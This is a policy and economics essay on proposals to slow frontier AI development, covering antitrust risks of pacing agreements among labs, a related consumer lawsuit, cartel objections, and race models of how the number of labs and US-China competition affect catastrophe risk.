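Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait delays a lab more when the danger is greater. If a new model makes research 10% faster, waiting 90 days to use it sets a lab back by about 8 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets the lab back by 45 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would set it back by only 7. Much depends on who decides whether a model is "much more capable", since a lab could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none qualifies.

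| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Developers, through common industry standards | Congress and a qualified agency |
| What the limit depends on | Perplexity and other evaluations | Capability relative to safety, plus a fixed waiting period |
| Who enforces it | Each developer, by keeping its commitment | Regulators with power to block a model |
| Who can check | Anyone who trusts the published scores, and independent evaluators | Regulators, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |

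OpenAI has started on the measurement, and Amodei has said more about enforcement, but neither has given a capability threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in a framework that OpenAI had published earlier in the year. The framework was much more specific about federal law overriding state law than about thresholds, measurements or assessors. Amodei instead wants federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they comply with the rules.

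Legal powers would not solve every verification problem. Mowshowitz supports risk reports but cannot see how to write a requirement that a determined lab couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it treats as its real policy. He has the same worry about mandatory tests, because most leading labs already test their models and a test changes nothing unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's answer is the power to block, but how useful that power is depends on whether the agency has the staff and political support to use it.

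Congress had made little progress on AI legislation by November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the chances of a bill to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If OpenAI reaches Pachocki's next range by early summer, the new Congress would have only a few months to act before then.

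### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Labs could agree on limits sooner than Congress could impose them, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts do not consider whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most genuine collaborations under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

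An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if a court classed such an agreement as a bare restriction, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society said cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court would not consider whether competition itself was harmful.

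Labs that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable are much safer under competition law than labs that promise one another to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about pace. They could have described a joint effort to develop safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

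David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the labs would be protected by the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The doctrine applies more easily to a rule that labs in a shared testing programme must finish the tests before release than to a general promise to improve models more slowly.

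Competitors can break the law by exchanging information, even if they don't promise to act on it. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had given each other their latest prices on request. OpenAI's perplexity scores carry less legal risk because they describe past results and the company published them. Privately exchanging future training schedules would be much riskier, but a lab would most want to see those schedules before it agreed to hold back. An independent body could reduce the risk, though not remove it, by collecting the schedules and telling each lab only whether the others were within the limit.

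Setting standards is a more familiar route, since competitors in many industries write technical safety standards together. A federal statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partly protects some joint research and standards work. It requires courts to use the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The standards have to be a minimum that each lab is free to exceed. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean emissions better than the law required. Labs that agreed not to exceed a common safety standard would run a similar risk.

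### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

In September, Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that some coordination might need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

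Four consumers sued on 18 September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they cite the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

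Public agreement with an idea is weak evidence of a binding deal, and the release of twelve models in the six weeks to 18 November hardly looks like a successful slowdown. Anthropic also told investors that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", which helps its legal defence but makes the call less convincing as a pledge. Lehane's remark could be more damaging because it confirms private contact, though he could have meant lawful work on safety. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling did not decide whether anyone broke the law.

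The plaintiffs' theory is a problem for conditional commitments in general. If a lab announces "we will delay if our rivals do", that could be read as an offer, and any rival that then delays appears to accept it. Stating the conditions more clearly makes the commitments work better in theory, but it also makes them more useful to a plaintiff.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favorable letter would reassure labs about a government challenge, but it would not stop lawsuits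 by private plaintiffs like the four consumers, who are seeking three times their losses.

Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes avoids most of this difficulty. If a statute imposed the same waiting period on every lab, each could comply without a promise from its rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to government from competition claims. OpenAI's common limits would need either this kind of legal backing or a very carefully designed standard.

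### Safety rule or cartel

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described the request for an exemption as a pretext for a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse, but proposes a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. A cartel would make economic sense for AI labs, because two companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly could spend less on training and still keep their customers, who would have no better alternative.

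Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made a related objection to Amodei's law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, quotes his argument that the incumbents can afford armies of lawyers and would end up writing the rules. If compliance cost a lab $50 million a year, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's annual run rate but 5% of the revenue of a rival with $1 billion in sales.

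Amodei replies that the law would exempt smaller companies. The exemption protects a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, such as Argil. It does less for a lab trying to overtake the leaders, because the rules would apply to it just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI answers that it wants a market "in which many companies can succeed" (quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*), but any incumbent could say the same.

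A capability limit's effect on the leaders is better evidence against the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic would reach the limit first and have to wait while Google, Meta and the Chinese labs caught up, if those labs kept to their usual pace. A cartel would not normally choose a rule that gave away its members' technical lead. But the same limit would stop a challenger from overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic with a better model, and the two would keep their customers, computing contracts and brands. A temporary limit that rises as safety improves would protect them less than a permanent one.

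The choice of test and assessors could also favour an incumbent. OpenAI's perplexity score uses OpenAI's code and way of splitting text, so other labs have reason to want a different test. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that Amodei's evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. METR takes no payment from the labs for its risk assessments, which answers part of the objection about financial ties, though personal ties could still affect its judgement. Under Amodei's second principle, a government agency would license the testers, so it could require them to disclose such ties and could refuse to license those with serious conflicts of interest.

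## One leading lab, two or several

Critics who call OpenAI and Anthropic a cartel want more labs close to the lead, while some people who worry about catastrophe want fewer. In the formal models, having fewer labs usually leads to a slower race and more safety work. But those models leave out how much power a single lab would have, and whether a regulator could judge its precautions without another lab's to compare them with.

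### Two reasons to race

Gan models three racing labs that each spend 5% of their computing power on safety and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. In the model, a common rule on capability research would lengthen the last stage before AI surpasses human scientists from 18 months to 69.

The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% when all three are level. Each lab also puts the others at risk, because a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. When a lab decides how fast to go, it counts only its own third of that loss.

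The two forces multiply each other. One more month of delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win. To offset this 2.75% loss, the month has to lower the cumulative hazard by three times as much, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so nobody's chance of winning changes and all the danger counts. A reduction of 0.0025 is then enough to justify the month.

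The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force at a time. The 37 months come from applying the paper's formula.

| Situation of the three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
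| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The race and the common rule differ by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. If labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest eliminates only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

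These numbers describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether competition makes labs race that hard. With a starting probability of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the danger that labs impose on each other becomes the larger cause.

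The calibration fails in some plausible cases. If the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on a 50% research share, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but the comparable figure should be higher because Gan's probability assumes a full-speed takeoff. The calibration fails too if a year's pause at the start would leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using capable models rather than training stronger ones. The labs may still race in these cases, and with a short period and the original strength of contest, they race even harder.

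### Adding labs

| Number of labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In Gan's formula, a single lab has the same incentives as several labs under a common rule, because it has no rivals to beat or endanger. A real monopolist would probably not slow down as much as the formula implies, because the model ignores income from customers during development. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation of the processor market, Intel improved its chips slightly faster without AMD as a competitor.

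The table also assumes total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds danger of its own, labs do not always speed up as others join, but in Gan's examples the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

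Suppose four firms each have a one-in-four chance of winning a prize worth 100, but there is a 40% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and leaves every firm with a loss of 50. Each firm's expected result is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50, or −5. A firm that quits still loses 50 if its rivals cause the disaster. Even if its quitting cut the chance of disaster to 30%, its expected result would be −15, so it stays in. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this may explain why executives warn about AI while building it. The executives may also sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

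More money and computing power per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, these extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to put into precautions as well as speed. Above that number, they make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore improve safety in a crowded market but reduce it in a market with two or three firms.

### When one lab holds back

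If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common limit alone, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the limit would achieve if it bound all three. For a looser limit of 10%, the figure is 30%.

Whether rivals respond to one lab's small slowdown depends partly on how many labs there are. If there are two level labs, one lab's slowdown makes the other more confident of winning, so extra speed gains it less and it slows down a little too. With more labs, each starts with a smaller chance of winning, and a rival's slowdown brings it closer to an even chance, where speed matters most. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and with four labs, more than eight times. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread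 when there are two labs than when there are several, although the effect may be small.

The White House Accord provides for safety audits but lets each lab choose its own speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety spending under a common rule. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

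If all labs immediately published every capability finding, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common rule's pace without any agreement. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign labs. The two leaders' position on openness is also mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes them as allies on the issue in July, but two days later OpenAI joined a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

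### A lead to spend, or a rival to compare

A lab that is far ahead loses less by being cautious. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize, and by Gan's formula this reduces its expected payoff by 2.5% when three labs are level, but by only about 1.3% when the lab is two years ahead of both rivals. OpenAI's history fits this, since it gave testers far longer with GPT-4, which then led the field for a year, than with o3, which faced close competitors.

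But a leader can also use its lead to get further ahead, and outsiders would have little power to stop it. If a careless leader refused an inspection, the government would have no equivalent supplier to turn to, unlike in the Pentagon dispute.

A regulator with only one lab to oversee also has trouble telling whether that lab's precautions are good. Economists have studied this problem in local monopolies such as water companies. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing the price each regulated firm receives on the costs of similar firms instead of its own.

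Suppose two water companies in different towns each spend 10 per household. If each may charge what it spends, neither gains by cutting costs. If each may instead charge what the other spends, a company that cuts its costs to 8 can still charge 10 and keep the difference. The other company has the same reason to cut, and once both spend 8, both charge 8.

An AI regulator could compare safeguards in a similar way. If one lab's filters let through 2% of dangerous requests and its rival's let through 6%, the regulator knows that 2% is achievable and can press the weaker lab to match it. With only the weaker lab to look at, it might think 6% was the best anyone could do. Something like this happened in July without a regulator, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records.

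A regulator needs at least two firms to make a comparison, but two firms can collude to undermine it. In the water example, if both companies let their costs drift up to 12, both can charge 12. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) studies two identical firms under this kind of regulation and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm that tells the truth. An AI regulator might similarly give lighter treatment to a lab that reveals a weakness both labs share.

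British water regulation shows how much a regulator can value having several firms to compare. In a document on water mergers, the UK government (2013) describes comparison as more effective when there are more companies. When water companies merge, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to consider whether losing one would harm the regulator's ability to compare the rest. In a case involving the water group Pennon, the CMA found that a merger would probably make the regulator's cost models less precise.

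AI labs are harder to compare than water companies because their products change every few weeks and much of their safety work is secret. A comparison also shows only which lab is more careful, and both may be far from careful enough.

Lawmakers can also compare the rivals' policy proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal oversight eight days apart in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Anthropic's plan would let the government block a model, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not. If there had been only one leading lab, lawmakers would have had no rival proposal to compare with its plan.

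With five leading labs instead of two, a regulator could make more comparisons, but an agreement among the labs would be more likely to break. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two labs would have an 81% chance of holding, and one among five would have only a 59% chance.

### Merging the labs into one project

A single project would end racing between American labs. It could also be easier to protect, since with several labs, a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to break into only the least secure one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds the security argument less clear than it looks, because one project might have more resources for security but provoke larger attacks earlier, and government help or better technology could also protect several projects.

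The effect of a merger on the race with China is uncertain too. The merged project would have more computing power than any of its parts, but China might speed up in response.

The strongest objection to a single project is that whoever controlled it would have enormous power. No other Western lab could check them, and the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that the design of the institution governing such a project would be extremely important, and that having several projects could ease much of the concern. Forethought considers the overall balance very unclear but tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate power. It prefers work on making either arrangement safer to campaigning for one project.

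Governments can get involved without merging all the labs. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private rivals to be more careful. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) proposed turning the two companies into public national labs if they failed financially. Anthropic's record share sale in November makes such a failure look unlikely for now.

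The models' results in favor of fewer labs are therefore not enough to justify a single project, because the models include the danger of an AI disaster but not the danger of people abusing control over AI. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is much the larger danger has a reasonable case for consolidation. Two or three labs under a common rule would keep some comparison between labs and some check on power, but only if the rule bound all of them.

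### A pact of two with other labs outside

A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down could last only until an outsider caught up. Suppose their lead is *L* months and they develop at a fraction *g* of full speed, while an outsider develops at full speed. The outsider gains 1 − *g* months of progress every month and catches up after *L*/(1 − *g*) months. By then the two labs have given up *L* months of progress, whatever speed they chose. With a four-month lead, a complete pause could last four months and half speed could last eight, but both would postpone dangerous capabilities by four months.

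Gan's formulas also cover the case where two of three labs keep to the common limit while the third continues at racing speed. The probability of catastrophe would be about 40% instead of 75%. The third lab would finish 51 months earlier than the other two and have about a 96% chance of the prize, leaving them with 2% each. With such a large lead, it would have good reason to slow down, which would reduce the risk further. But each of the two labs keeping to the limit would be strongly tempted to break it.

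Google is the most important outsider because it is closest to the two leaders. Hassabis has supported pacing, and Google was already in talks with both labs in September, so a pact of three is possible. Google's run of Gemini 4 releases in the autumn makes that look less likely, and its executive Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. If Google keeps releasing models during that pause, Anthropic could lose customers without slowing the field much.

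Meta is less likely to join voluntarily. Axios reports that in July Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Amodei proposes regulation for such holdouts, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". An American law could bind Google and Meta, but not Chinese labs.

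### Whether American limits are enough

Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is six to seven months and would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American ones. It compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The labs learn from American models' answers, copy methods that already work and avoid paying for failed experiments.

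If American labs slow down, the Chinese labs that follow them would probably slow down somewhat too, so the United States could go slower for longer than the present gap suggests. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from release might even preserve the lead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. On this view, the United States could regulate its labs without waiting for an agreement with China.

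Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* was more optimistic in November 2025. It argued that America had ten times China's computing power, equivalent to one to two years of progress, and that safety rules would reduce that lead only slightly. The gap between actual models has turned out smaller, as one would expect if followers can copy leaders.

Amodei wants to use some of the American lead to pace AI development at home. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. His plan also includes talks with China and continued export controls. The controls could lengthen the American lead by limiting China's supply of chips.

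Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

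The AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest that the proposed measures would gain little time. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the takeoff, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty.

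Gan's scenario supports Lifland's concern about time, though not independently, because it uses the AI Futures Project's pessimistic starting assumptions. In the scenario, a common rule that adds at most a year, the upper end of Amodei's estimate of the lead, reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%. Reducing it to 6% takes more than four extra years. If safety research moves faster than Gan assumes, one extra year could reduce the risk much more.

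Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. The risk is that America would use up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree to anything. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.
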